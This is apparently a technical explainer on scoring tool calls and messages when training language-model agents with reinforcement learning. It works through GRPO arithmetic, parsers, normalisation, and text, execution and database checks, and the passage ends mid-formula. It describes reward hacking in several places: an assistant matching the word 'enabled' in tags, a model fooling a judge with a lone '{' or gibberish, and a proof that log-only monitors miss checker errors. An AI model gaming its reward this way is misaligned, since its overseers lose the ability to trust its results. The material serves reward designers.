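# Exact-match and similarity rewards for language-model agents: how to score tool calls and free-form answers

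## What an agent produces and what a reward does with it

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running software functions as well as writing text. An airline's agent, for example, can look up a booking, change it and tell the customer about the change. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task many times, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-reward attempts more likely. If a correct answer is available, the program can test whether the model's output equals it (exact match) or grade how much the output resembles it (soft similarity).

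Whether an exact-match or similarity reward works better depends largely on what the agent produced. A function call follows a fixed format and usually has few correct forms, while a sentence to a customer can be correct in hundreds of wordings. Many agents produce both in a single conversation, so their reward has to score both.

### One turn of an agent

A turn begins with the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions the model can call. Each tool has a name, a description and a set of parameters. In the training format used in *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), the model first writes its reasoning between two markers. It then writes a tool call in JSON, a plain-text format for named values. Software outside the model parses the call, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation history. The model then makes another call or writes a message to the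 user, using the updated history.

Suppose a traveller asks to move a flight to 10 December and stay in economy. The correct call is:

```
{"name": "change_flight",
 "arguments": {"booking": "Q7XK2M", "date": "2026-12-10", "cabin": "economy"}}
```

A shorter way to write this call is `change_flight(booking="Q7XK2M", date="2026-12-10", cabin="economy")`. The booking system confirms the change, and the agent writes "Your flight has been moved to 10 December". The training data stores this call and message as references, which are the correct outputs that a program compares with the model's outputs.

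Real airline agents have more to do than the agent in this example. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite of simulated customer service, includes an airline policy that requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes before updating the database. The policy also forbids calling a tool and messaging the user in the same output. The example here starts after the traveller has said yes, and the agent makes the call and sends the message in separate outputs.

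The call has few acceptable forms because the tool's definition determines most of it. There is only one right booking code, date and cabin, and the order of the arguments doesn't matter. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's average token entropy, roughly how uncertain its choice of the next word-piece is, stayed much lower in tool calls than in reasoning text. The paper attributes this to the more constrained structure of calls.

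Even an output with few possible forms can have more than one correct form. *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, avoids this by writing each task's instructions so that the policy allows only one outcome. But function-calling problems typically have several valid solutions, as Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *STAR*, and an all-or-nothing reward can punish those missing from the reference. Even the spelling of a single field can vary. The blog post *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) uses press releases from Afghanistan, and 197 of its 4,822 reference records spell a province "paktya" where the dataset otherwise has "paktia". Under plain string comparison, a model that gives the usual spelling is marked wrong on those records.

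Correct messages vary much more in wording than correct tool calls. If the reference is "Your flight has been moved to 10 December", then "You're now flying on 10 December" and "All done, the new date is December 10th" are both correct but share few words with it. "Your flight has been moved to 12 December" has seven of the reference's eight words but gives the traveller the wrong date.

### Reward, proxy and reward hacking

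A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a task, including all its calls and messages, and the reward is the number the rollout receives. The airline wants the right flight moved and the traveller correctly informed, but the program only computes a comparison with stored text. That comparison is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, writes $r^*$ for the reward the designer intends and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward the checker emits.

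Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that do not achieve the aim. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a proxy is hackable if one version of a model earns more proxy reward on average than another version but less true reward. The blog post on structured extraction quotes a case from the e-commerce company Shopify. When asked to select customers whose status was "enabled", Shopify's assistant learned to search for the word "enabled" in customers' tags instead of filtering on the account-status field.

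No one can tell from the training log alone whether this is happening. Moya and colleagues prove this for a checker that accepts every correct output and possibly some incorrect ones. Everything the checker accepts could be correct, or some of it could be wrong, and the model would receive the same rewards either way. The logs would therefore have the same distribution in both cases, so no monitor that reads only the log could tell them apart, however detailed the log is. Someone has to label accepted outputs independently to find out.

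### A score as a measure and as a training target

Researchers had similarity scores long before they had agents, and used them mostly to grade finished translation and summarisation systems. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that an evaluation metric and a reward model do the same job, since both take a text and return a number for its quality. An error in the score misstates a finished model's quality without changing the model, but during training the model changes in response to the score, including its errors. Gehrmann cites Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. When researchers first used word-overlap metrics as rewards, models produced non-fluent text that scored well.

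In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made a judge more accurate on a fixed test but less useful as a training reward. They fine-tuned a small language model that judged answers to mathematics problems. On a fixed set of difficult cases, it then recognised 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. Next, they used it as part of the reward for training another model. After about 450 iterations the training reward rose sharply, while the answers got worse according to GPT-4o, a stronger judge. The model in training had learned that a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish could get past the fine-tuned judge. Its best accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for a run that used the judge before fine-tuning.

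So a good score on a fixed test set is fairly weak evidence that a checker will make a good reward. Some model produced the outputs in that set before anyone trained against the checker, and presumably few of them were a lone "{".

### The arithmetic of GRPO

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the training method in most of the work discussed here. For each prompt the model produces a group of rollouts, and each rollout's reward counts only in relation to the rest of the group. If $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ the mean of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the rollout's advantage is

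$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more likely and a negative one makes them less likely.

Take four rollouts of the flight task under a binary reward, which pays 1 if everything required is correct and 0 otherwise. One rollout gets it right and three put in a wrong date. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 and three times 0.0625, which average to 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. The correct rollout's advantage is therefore 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (This follows Qian and colleagues in dividing by the number of rollouts, four. Dividing by three would give 1.5 and −0.5.)

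| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.144 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes the ordinary version, in which every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. If the agent makes a perfect call and then tells the traveller the wrong date, a binary reward for the whole rollout is 0. In the first group of the table, the update would then make both the perfect call and the bad message less likely.

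The third row shows the main argument for graded rewards. When all four rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, even if one rollout was a single digit away from success. The same happens when all four succeed. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $G$ independent rollouts, the chance that all succeed or all fail is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts, that chance is under 1% at $p = 0.5$, but 43% at $p = 0.1$ and 66% at $p = 0.05$, so the model tends to get no signal from hard prompts, where it has the most to learn.

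How often this happens varies widely. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that, when training a model to rewrite search queries, 18.34% of groups of eight contained only zeros. In an extreme case, reported in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a pass/fail reward gave credit to 21 of 6,000 answers, and an answer that scored 0.92 on the grading criteria received the same reward as a useless one. For tool calling, Liu and colleagues put the share of prompts without any signal at up to 80%, but that includes prompts on which every rollout was already correct, where a graded reward doesn't help. Their remedy was to skip prompts that the model had recently solved every time.

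*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a graded reward can help tool-using agents. The study trained copies of the same model with different rewards on one batch of rollouts from τ²-bench's retail tasks. On held-out tasks, the untrained model averaged 0.522 on a measure of how well its runs met the required conditions. Training with a binary reward lowered the average to 0.484, while training with a graded reward, based on how much of the database the agent had put right, raised it to 0.563. A version of the graded reward with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of its advantage over the binary one. This fits the explanation from silent groups, because a few levels are enough to give failed rollouts different rewards. The comparison covers only one update of the model, so it does not show how a full training run would turn out.

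In the last row of the table, all four rollouts are wrong, but a graded reward gives 0.67 to the one that got two of three arguments right and 0.33 to the rest. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges this small gap, so the best failure gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as the fully correct rollout in the first row. GRPO therefore reinforces the best rollout in a group even when every rollout is wrong. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes, leaves out the division, which would reduce the advantages to 0.25 for the best failure and 0.75 for the correct rollout. If all four rewards are identical, the advantages are still zero and the group provides no training signal.

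### Rejecting correct outputs and paying for wrong ones

Every scoring rule for calls or messages makes some mix of false negatives, where it rejects a correct output, and false positives, where it rewards a wrong one. Exact match applied to the traveller's message rejects the correct answer "You're now flying on 10 December". Scoring by shared words gives a high reward to "Your flight has been moved to 12 December", even though the date is wrong.

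In GRPO, rejecting a correct message can give it a negative advantage, so training makes that message less likely. Suppose two of four messages are correct but exact match accepts only one. The true rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, which would give both correct messages an advantage of 1. Exact match instead gives 1, 0, 0, 0, and the second correct message gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the two wrong ones. Rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers. Those that Huang and colleagues tested on mathematics were almost never wrong when they accepted an answer, but they rejected 14% of correct ones on average. Rules can miss equivalences such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

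Partial credit can cause the opposite error, rewarding a failed attempt more than a successful one. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) trained an agent to operate phone apps, giving it 1 point for each step that a judge model approved and 10 points for finishing the task. Each attempt was limited to 30 steps. An agent that finished in three approved steps would earn 13 points, while one that took 20 approved steps without finishing would earn 20.

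Gupta and Joshi combine the two error rates in one formula. Let $\rho^-$ be the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects and $\rho^+$ the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. If errors are random within each class, the average reward for correct outputs exceeds the average for wrong ones by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. A perfect checker has $J = 1$. A checker that rejects 30% of correct outputs and accepts 10% of wrong ones has $J = 0.6$, so the model learns from a weaker signal. At $J = 0$, the reward carries no information about correctness.

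In experiments, rewarding wrong outputs did more harm than rejecting correct ones, although this formula predicts equal harm. Gupta and Joshi cite Rad's work on code generation, in which a model trained with an error-free reward scored 20.8. With $J$ held at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most of the errors were rejections of correct outputs and 14.6 when most were rewards for wrong ones. Those errors were random. Systematic errors can do more harm, because the model can learn to produce a particular wrong output that earns the reward every time. $J$, measured before training, doesn't show whether this will happen.

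## Checking a tool call by its text, its execution or its effect

A program can check the flight agent's tool call by comparing its text with the reference, by running it and comparing what it returns, or by comparing the booking database afterwards with the state a correct agent would have left. Comparing text needs only the stored reference and the tool's definition. Running the call needs a working tool, and comparing databases needs a copy of the airline's records that the program can reset before every rollout. Ni and colleagues give the difficulty of simulating realistic tool responses as one reason training rewards often rely on parsed text or a judge model instead.

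### Parsing the output

The model's output is one long string, so the program first has to find the call in it. Ni and colleagues require exactly one marked block of reasoning, followed by calls, each between its own pair of markers. Each call must be a single JSON object with two keys, `name` and `arguments`. The name must belong to an available tool, and every argument must appear in that tool's definition. An output that breaks any of these rules gets a reward of −1. A call that leaves out the date still passes, because the rules only forbid unknown arguments. The missing date shows up later, in the comparison with the reference.

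Other checkers are more lenient. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, train one copy of a model on tasks that another copy writes, and they read its calls with what they term a "super-relaxed loader". The loader accepts strict JSON, JSON inside a code fence, and Python's notation with single quotes. It then rewrites whatever it finds as a list of calls in the standard form of a name and arguments. If the model writes a single call outside a list, the loader makes a list of one. If the arguments stand beside the name instead of under `arguments`, the loader gathers them up. Ni and colleagues' format check would reject the following call, while the relaxed loader would read it correctly:

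```
{'name': 'change_flight', 'booking': 'Q7XK2M', 'date': '2026-12-10', 'cabin': 'economy'}
```

This flat layout becomes ambiguous if the tool has its own parameter called `name`, as a tool for correcting a passenger's name might.

The loader rejects placeholders such as `[...]`, which get zero reward. In Python, `[...]` is a valid list, so a parser that allows Python notation could otherwise accept an unfilled template as an answer.

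The choice of parser can greatly affect the reward. Ni and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to imitate example calls in JSON. Its score fell from 27.2 to 2.1 on ACEBench, which requires Python-style calls, but only from 47.3 to 44.6 on another function-calling test. They attribute the ACEBench drop to overfitting to the JSON format. With a strict parser, the model would therefore get almost no reward even though it may often have picked the right tool. A relaxed parser, however, can reward calls that the deployed software can't read. It is probably safest to use the same parser in training and deployment.

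### Bringing values to a standard form

Two parsed calls can still differ in ways that don't matter. One may have the number 2 where the other has the string "2", or a name may end with a stray space. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) convert numeric strings to numbers and ignore letter case when comparing values. Acikgoz and colleagues also convert numbers, and they ignore differences in whitespace.

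Without such clean-up, exact match rejects correct calls. Ni and colleagues give two examples from their training data. A user asked whether https://example.com was running WordPress, and the model called `check_wordpress` with that address. The reference call also contained `user_agent="Mozilla/5.0"`, an optional argument that the user had never mentioned. Another user wanted the brands available for A4 label sheets, and the model wrote `format="a4"` where the reference had "A4". A binary reward gave both calls 0. (Ni and colleagues' own similarity reward gives them 0.5 and 1.)

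The checker can fix the WordPress example by filling in missing defaults from the tool's definition before comparing the calls. If "Mozilla/5.0" is the declared default, the two calls become identical. Ignoring capitalization fixes the label example, provided the label service accepts a lower-case "a4". Ni and colleagues treat that call as functionally correct, but only running it would show whether it is.

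Every clean-up rule makes some different strings equal, and some of those strings mean different things:

| Clean-up rule | Harmless merge | Harmful merge |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore letter case | "A4" and "a4" | `Report.txt` and `report.txt`, two separate files on Linux |
| Convert numeric strings to numbers | "2" and 2 passengers | customer numbers "00412" and "412" |
| Remove punctuation | "10/12/2026" and "10-12-2026" | software versions "1.12" and "11.2" |
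| Treat true as 1 | `refundable=true` and `refundable=1` | `bags=true` and `bags=1`, if the tool rejects the former |

A checker that converts text to numbers can confuse long order numbers. Computers usually store decimal numbers with 53 binary digits of precision, which is not enough to represent every whole number above $2^{53}$, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. The order numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 therefore become the same number after conversion, and the checker would accept one in place of the other. Acikgoz and colleagues avoid this by treating long numeric strings as identifiers and comparing them as text.

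Different short codes can also become equal when converted to numbers. Suppose the traveller's booking code were 4E1234 and the agent changed booking 7E5210. Python reads both strings as numbers in scientific notation, $4 \times 10^{1234}$ and $7 \times 10^{5210}$. Both are too large to store, so Python converts them to infinity and counts them as equal. A rule that exempts only long strings of digits from conversion would miss this case. A safer rule converts a value only if the tool's definition declares it a number. `passengers` then becomes a number and `booking` stays a string, whatever characters it contains.

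### Pairing calls with references

If two travellers are moving their flights together, the agent has to call `change_flight` twice, once for booking Q7XK2M and once for R4TN8P. The order of the calls doesn't matter, but a checker that compares each call with the reference in the same position would reject the reverse order. Examples with several calls are common in some training data. In xLAM, one of the three datasets that Laskar and colleagues used, they make up 54.2% of the examples.

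Order-free checkers first pair each predicted call with a reference call. Ni and colleagues go through the predicted calls one at a time, matching each to the unused reference call with the same tool name and the most similar arguments. Acikgoz and colleagues do the same starting from the reference calls. The checker then compares the tool names, argument names and values in each pair. Under exact match, the output scores 1 only if everything agrees.

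A checker that pairs calls with references one at a time, taking the best available match for each, can reject a correct output when a reference accepts several values. Suppose one traveller would accept either 10 or 11 December, the other would accept only 10 December, and the tool that books their seats takes only a date. The agent correctly books one seat on each day. If the checker pairs the 10 December call with the flexible reference, the 11 December call is left with the reference that accepts only 10 December, and the check fails. An algorithm that chooses all the pairings together avoids this. *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method, the Hungarian algorithm, to pair the columns of two database results.

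The checker also has to account for extra calls. Laskar and colleagues define exact match as the share of examples in which the model reproduces all the reference calls. Taken literally, this definition would accept an agent that moved the right flight but also cancelled the return journey. Their training reward subtracts 0.1 for each extra call, but an exact check should require the same number of calls as the reference.

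Order-free matching is unsuitable when one call depends on another. If a change requires booking a new seat and cancelling the old one, an agent that cancels first could leave the traveller with no seat. A checker can avoid this problem by ignoring order only among calls the model issues together and comparing successive steps in sequence.

### Comparing text with a list of accepted values

The best-known text check comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of how well models call functions. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, turn each call into an abstract syntax tree, which records the function and its arguments but not the spacing or the order of named arguments. The checker can then examine each part separately. The check covers parameter names, types and structures, according to the documentation of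 EvalScope, a software package that runs the benchmark. Ding adds, in a guide to the benchmark, that the rules for parameter names and default values differ between Python, Java and JavaScript.

Instead of a single correct value, a reference of this kind can hold a list of accepted values for each argument. For the flight, it might be:

```
change_flight:
  booking: ["Q7XK2M"]
  date:    ["2026-12-10", "10 December 2026"]
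  cabin:   ["economy", (absent)]
```

The same method would accept both calls that the binary reward rejected in Ni and colleagues' data. The list for `user_agent` would allow the argument to be omitted, and the list for `format` would include "a4".

A list only works if someone can write down all the correct values. Suppose `change_flight` also had a `reason` argument. "Traveller's request" and "customer asked to travel later" would both be correct. No list could cover every such phrase, so the check would reject correct calls.

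Text comparison also accepts wrong calls when the reference itself is wrong. *Tool-R0* includes a task that its model wrote late in training, in which the user wants to fly from New York to Paris "in first week of July 2023" but the reference call gives 1 June as the departure date. An agent that correctly chose a date in July would fail the check, and one that chose 1 June would pass. Acikgoz and colleagues filter the generated tasks, keeping those on which the model's repeated answers agree with the reference. This removes many random errors, but a mistake that the model makes consistently can pass the filter.

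Berkeley's page for the BFCL package, whose latest release dates from March 2026, lists four versions of the benchmark. The original tested simple and parallel calls, V2 added functions contributed by companies and open-source users, and V3 added conversations of several turns. V4 added web search, memory and a test of sensitivity to the output format. G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's code repository, dates the V4 announcement to 17 July 2025. According to EvalScope, web search and memory make up 40% of V4's overall score, multi-turn tasks 30%, and the single-turn categories, where the syntax-tree check is mainly used, only 20%. The overall score therefore measures much more than how well a model matches reference calls.

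### Running the call and comparing results

Different calls can return the same result. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a UK government version of the test, reproduces a BFCL item whose reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. This call returns the probability of exactly 5 successes in 20 trials when each succeeds with probability 0.6, which is about 0.0013. An agent could instead count failures and call the function with `k=15` and `p=0.4`. The result would be the same because exactly 5 successes means exactly 15 failures. A text check would reject this call, but a check on the result should accept it.

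The checker still needs a rule for when two results are equal. The two binomial calls multiply the same quantities in a different order, and rounding can make their results differ in the last decimal place. Exact comparison would then reject a correct call. A tolerance prevents this but also accepts small errors. Tian and colleagues, who train a model to write database queries, allow a 1% difference when they give partial credit for numbers in a result. The same tolerance would accept $504 for a $500 fare.

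Execution is useful for checking database queries because equivalent queries can be written differently. The conditions "economy AND December" and "December AND economy" select the same rows, and longer equivalent queries can differ in almost every word. Tian and colleagues therefore give full accuracy credit if the predicted query and the reference return identical results, and compare the structure of the queries only when the results differ.

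However, a faulty query can return the same result as the correct one. Suppose the airline wants a list of economy passengers and the agent forgets to filter by cabin. If everyone in the test database is flying economy, the agent's query still returns the right list. Empty results are worse, because all queries that return nothing match each other. Tian and colleagues threw out reference queries with empty results when they built their data, which removes the worst of these coincidences. Running each query on a second database with different contents would expose many of the rest.

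Execution results are least informative for tools that change something. The booking system in the flight example might return only "confirmed", even if the agent moved the flight to 12 December, so a checker that compared only results would accept the wrong date.

BFCL has also used this kind of check. EvalScope's documentation for V3 describes running the model's calls to see whether they work. V4's list of categories has no separate group for executable calls, but the multi-turn tasks still compare the state of the simulated system at the end of each turn.

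### Comparing the final database

τ-bench ignores how the agent reached its result. When the conversation ends, it compares the database with an annotated target state. The agent can search for flights in any order, make a mistake and correct it, or combine two changes in one call. If the final records are right, it passes this check. The benchmark also checks that the agent told the customer any facts that the task requires, since the database holds no trace of what the agent wrote.

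The table below applies all three kinds of check to the flight task. It assumes that the text check doesn't fill in defaults, that `change_flight` keeps the current cabin if the call doesn't specify one, and that the tool returns only "confirmed".

| What the agent does | Text of the calls | Returned results | Final database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out `cabin`, so the booking stays in economy | Reject | Accept | Accept |
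| Moves the flight to 12 December | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Opens a stranger's booking, then makes the correct call | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Makes the correct call before the traveller has said yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Looking up the stranger's booking passes the database check because reading a record doesn't change it. No check in the table detects that the traveller never said yes, because consent would appear in the conversation, not in the call. An airline that cares about consent has to test for it separately, for example by requiring a message from the traveller between the agent's summary and the call.

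A database check can also reject correct behaviour if a task has more than one acceptable outcome. *SABER* (2025) audited τ-bench and found retail tasks in which the customer says to pay with "the credit card" but has several cards on file. An agent that picks a different card from the annotator's leaves the database in a different state and fails. *SABER* also found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks and released a corrected version of the benchmark, τ-Bench Verified.

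These faults are common. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of a university leaderboard for agents, reports known problems in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some answer keys contain values of the wrong type or the wrong passenger details. Some tasks refer to dates in the past, so the agent cannot carry out the request. In others, the answer key breaks the policy, for instance by cancelling a flight that the agent is not allowed to cancel. Princeton HAL now offers a clean subset of the remaining 26 tasks.

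Answer keys that violate the policy would do the most damage in training. An agent that correctly refuses the cancellation gets a reward of 0, while one that cancels gets 1. GRPO would then make the violation more likely, and the change would look like progress in an evaluation that uses the same keys.

The current version of the benchmark, τ³-Bench, fixes many of these tasks. Barres, one of its developers, says it was released on 18 March 2026. Sierra, the company behind it, says it includes users' corrections to the existing domains. Future AGI counts more than 75 task fixes and notes that the original repository now has a warning that its tasks are out of date. The new version also adds a banking domain. According to Inspect Evals, the agent there has to find many of its tools in a collection of documents before it can call them. Scores on the 2024 airline tasks are not comparable with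 scores on the corrected ones.

τ-bench is not unusual. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 168 benchmarks and found critical issues in over 25.7% of the tasks. Removing the faulty tasks raised average performance by nearly 10% on each of two well-known tests of coding and terminal use. Since a reward uses the same kind of answer key, a developer should read a sample of the reference answers before training on them, especially for tasks that a strong model always fails.

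### When the correct action is no call

Suppose the traveller writes "Please move my flight" and gives no date. The agent should ask for one, so the reference contains a message and no tool call. Laskar and colleagues give such an example a reward of 1 if the model makes no call and 0 if it makes any.

How much this rule affects training depends on how often the correct action is to make no tool call. This is the case for 73.3% of examples in the Glaive dataset, 56.1% in ToolACE and 0% in xLAM. A model trained only on xLAM never gets a reward for making no call, because every example requires one. On Glaive, a model that never called a tool would still get the full reward on almost three quarters of the examples. Developers who mix datasets should check the share of no-call examples in the mix and report accuracy separately for examples with and without a call.

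The rule also needs a parser that detects any attempted call, even a malformed one. If the agent tries to call `change_flight` with an invented date but forgets a closing bracket, a parser that recognizes only valid calls will find none, and the agent will get the full reward for abstaining.

Even then, the rule scores only the agent's tool calls, so its messages need a separate check. "Which date would you like?" and "Your flight has been moved" would both earn 1 because neither contains a call, although the second is false.

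Models have trouble withholding a call when they should. Tian and colleagues built a test of 1,262 database questions, about half of which call for a clarifying question or a refusal instead of a query. When a question was about a column missing from the database, five general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, responded correctly between 0% and 19% of the time. Their own much smaller model reached 93% after training. It had an advantage because its training examples came from the same generator as the test, but the result shows that models can learn this behaviour. BFCL also tests this behaviour, which counts for 10% of the V4 score.

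A harmless but unnecessary call is harder to score. In an example from Ni and colleagues, the model had already looked up San Francisco's airport when the user asked for the airport's international code and number of runways. The reference response answers directly, but the model looked up the airport again. Ni and colleagues score this as 0, while a rival reward that judges individual steps gave it 1. A database check would also accept the call, because the lookup changed nothing. Zero seems harsh if the second lookup takes a fraction of a second and leads to a correct answer. It is more reasonable if lookups are slow or expensive, or if the agent has started to make them routinely. A small penalty per call would reflect the added time or expense more accurately than treating the lookup as an error.

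### Choosing a check for each argument

The choice depends on whether someone can list the correct values in advance. If so, comparing text is cheap and gives an exact answer. If many expressions produce the same result and the tool only reads data, the program should run the call. If the tool changes data and several sequences of calls are acceptable, the program should compare the final database. A single call can need more than one of these, because its arguments differ:

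| Type of argument | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `booking="Q7XK2M"` | Exact text, with no conversion to a number; ignore case only if the tool does |
| Fixed option | `cabin="economy"` | List of accepted values |
| Number | `passengers=2` | Convert to the declared type, then require equality |
| Date | `date="2026-12-10"` | Convert to one date format that the tool accepts, then require equality |
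| Optional argument | `user_agent="Mozilla/5.0"` | Fill in the default, or accept its absence |
| Query or formula | a database search | Run it and compare results, on more than one database if possible |
| Free text | `reason="traveller's request"` | Leave it out of the exact check and grade it as a message |

For `change_flight`, this means comparing the booking code, date and cabin as text. If the agent also has to choose among several flights or split a group booking, a database check is worth the extra work of maintaining a resettable copy of the database. Developers can still run the text check alongside the database check and read the rollouts where the two disagree, since those are the most likely to reveal a missing accepted value or a faulty answer key.

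## Giving partial credit for a nearly correct call

Suppose the agent gets everything right except one digit, writing `date="2026-12-11"` instead of `date="2026-12-10"`. A binary reward gives this call 0, the same as a call that cancels the flight or an output of random characters. A partial-credit reward gives points for the correct parts, here the tool, the argument names, the booking code and the cabin. This lets GRPO rank failed attempts, but it also rewards a call that would put the traveller on the wrong flight.

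### Adding up names, arguments and values

The reward in *ToolRL* adds three scores. Qian and colleagues first compare the set of tool names in the reference calls, $N_G$, with the set in the predicted calls, $N_P$:

$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

This is the number of names in both sets divided by the number in either. They then pair the predicted calls with the reference calls, compute the same ratio for the argument names in each pair, and sum these ratios to get $r_{\text{param}}$. The last score, $r_{\text{value}}$, counts the reference arguments whose values the predicted calls reproduce exactly.

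The program chooses the pairing with the highest total, $R_{\max}$. It divides this by the highest total possible, which is 1 for the names, 1 for each reference call and 1 for each reference argument, and stretches the result to run from −3 to 3:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3, \qquad S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_j |\text{keys}(G_j)|$$

The call with the wrong date gets 1 point for the tool name, 1 for the argument names and 2 out of 3 for the values. Its total is 4 out of 5, so the reward is 6 × 0.8 − 3 = 1.8, which is 80% of the way from the worst score to the best. Because values have to match exactly, a date that is one day off gets the same score as one that is three months off.

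The negative half of the scale has no effect of its own because GRPO standardizes rewards within each group. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages practically unchanged. The scale matters only because it sets how much correctness counts relative to a separate format reward, which adds 1 if the required markers appear in the right order. Correctness can change the total by up to 6 points, and format by 1.

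Qian and colleagues tested this balance by shrinking the correctness range to between −1 and 1. The overall BFCL score fell from 46.2 to 39.5 for Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters), from 53.0 to 51.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 44.1 to 42.5 for Llama-3.2-3B. They also tried starting with format and correctness on equal scales and slowly shifting towards correctness. This did slightly better than the original reward on both 3B models and slightly worse on the 1.5B model. An abrupt shift after 30 training steps did worse than the original reward on all three.

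Laskar and colleagues use fixed weights instead:

$$R = \max(0,\; 0.2f + 0.3n + 0.5a - 0.1e)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the output parses; otherwise the whole reward is 0. The program pairs calls by tool name, and $n$ is the share of reference calls it pairs. For each pair, it computes the share of reference arguments with the correct value, and $a$ is the average of these shares. Finally, $e$ is the number of surplus calls. The call with the wrong date therefore gets a reward of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83.

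Acikgoz and colleagues give 0.2 for the tool name, 0.3 for argument names and 0.5 for values, and reward format separately. A call with the wrong date also scores 0.83 under their scheme, but they treat a missing date differently. Their value score covers only arguments that appear in both calls, so an agent that leaves the date out still gets full marks for values. It scores 0.8 on argument names, for a total of 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.94.

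Rewarding a missing date more than a wrong one may be reasonable in this case. A booking system that requires a date will reject the incomplete call but carry out the wrong one. Omitting an optional argument, however, can do real harm. If the traveller had asked for business class and the agent left out `cabin`, the traveller would stay in economy without any error message.

### Paying for similar strings

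In all three of these rewards, a value is either right or wrong. Ni and colleagues also give credit for values that look alike. Their reward, Sim-RL, scores a predicted call $p$ against a reference call $g$ as

$$\text{sim}(p,g) = \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{keys}(p) \cap \text{keys}(g)} s(p_k, g_k)}{|\text{keys}(p) \cup \text{keys}(g)|}$$

Numbers and true/false values get an $s$ of 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. For strings, $s$ is the ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If one value is a number and the other a string, the program converts both to strings and requires them to be equal, so 2 and "2" match.

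The wrong date's score depends on what ROUGE-L counts as a word. Ni and colleagues say only that their version ignores letter case. This fits Google's widely used rouge-score package, which converts text to lower case and splits it at every character that isn't a letter or a digit. The package would turn the two dates into "2026 12 11" and "2026 12 10", which share two of their three words. The date would then score 0.67 and the call (1 + 0.67 + 1)/3 = 0.89. If the text were split only at spaces, each date would be a single word, so the date would score 0 and the call 0.67. If individual characters were compared, nine of the ten would match, so the date would score 0.9 and the call 0.97.

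The rouge-score tokenizer splits dates at hyphens, so the wrong date scores 0.67 because two of its three parts match. A booking code with one wrong letter has no hyphens, so it counts as one wrong word and scores 0. A correct date in a different format, "10 December 2026", shares only one word in order with "2026-12-10" and scores 0.33, half as much as the wrong date. Converting dates to one format before scoring fixes the correct date's score, but the wrong date still gets 0.67. Comparing identifiers and the converted dates exactly, and keeping ROUGE-L for free text such as a `reason` argument, fixes both scores.

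For several calls, Sim-RL adds up the similarities of the paired calls and divides by the number of distinct calls:

$$R_{\text{fc}} = \frac{\sum_i \text{sim}(p_i, g_{\sigma(i)})}{|P| + |G| - |P \cap G|}$$

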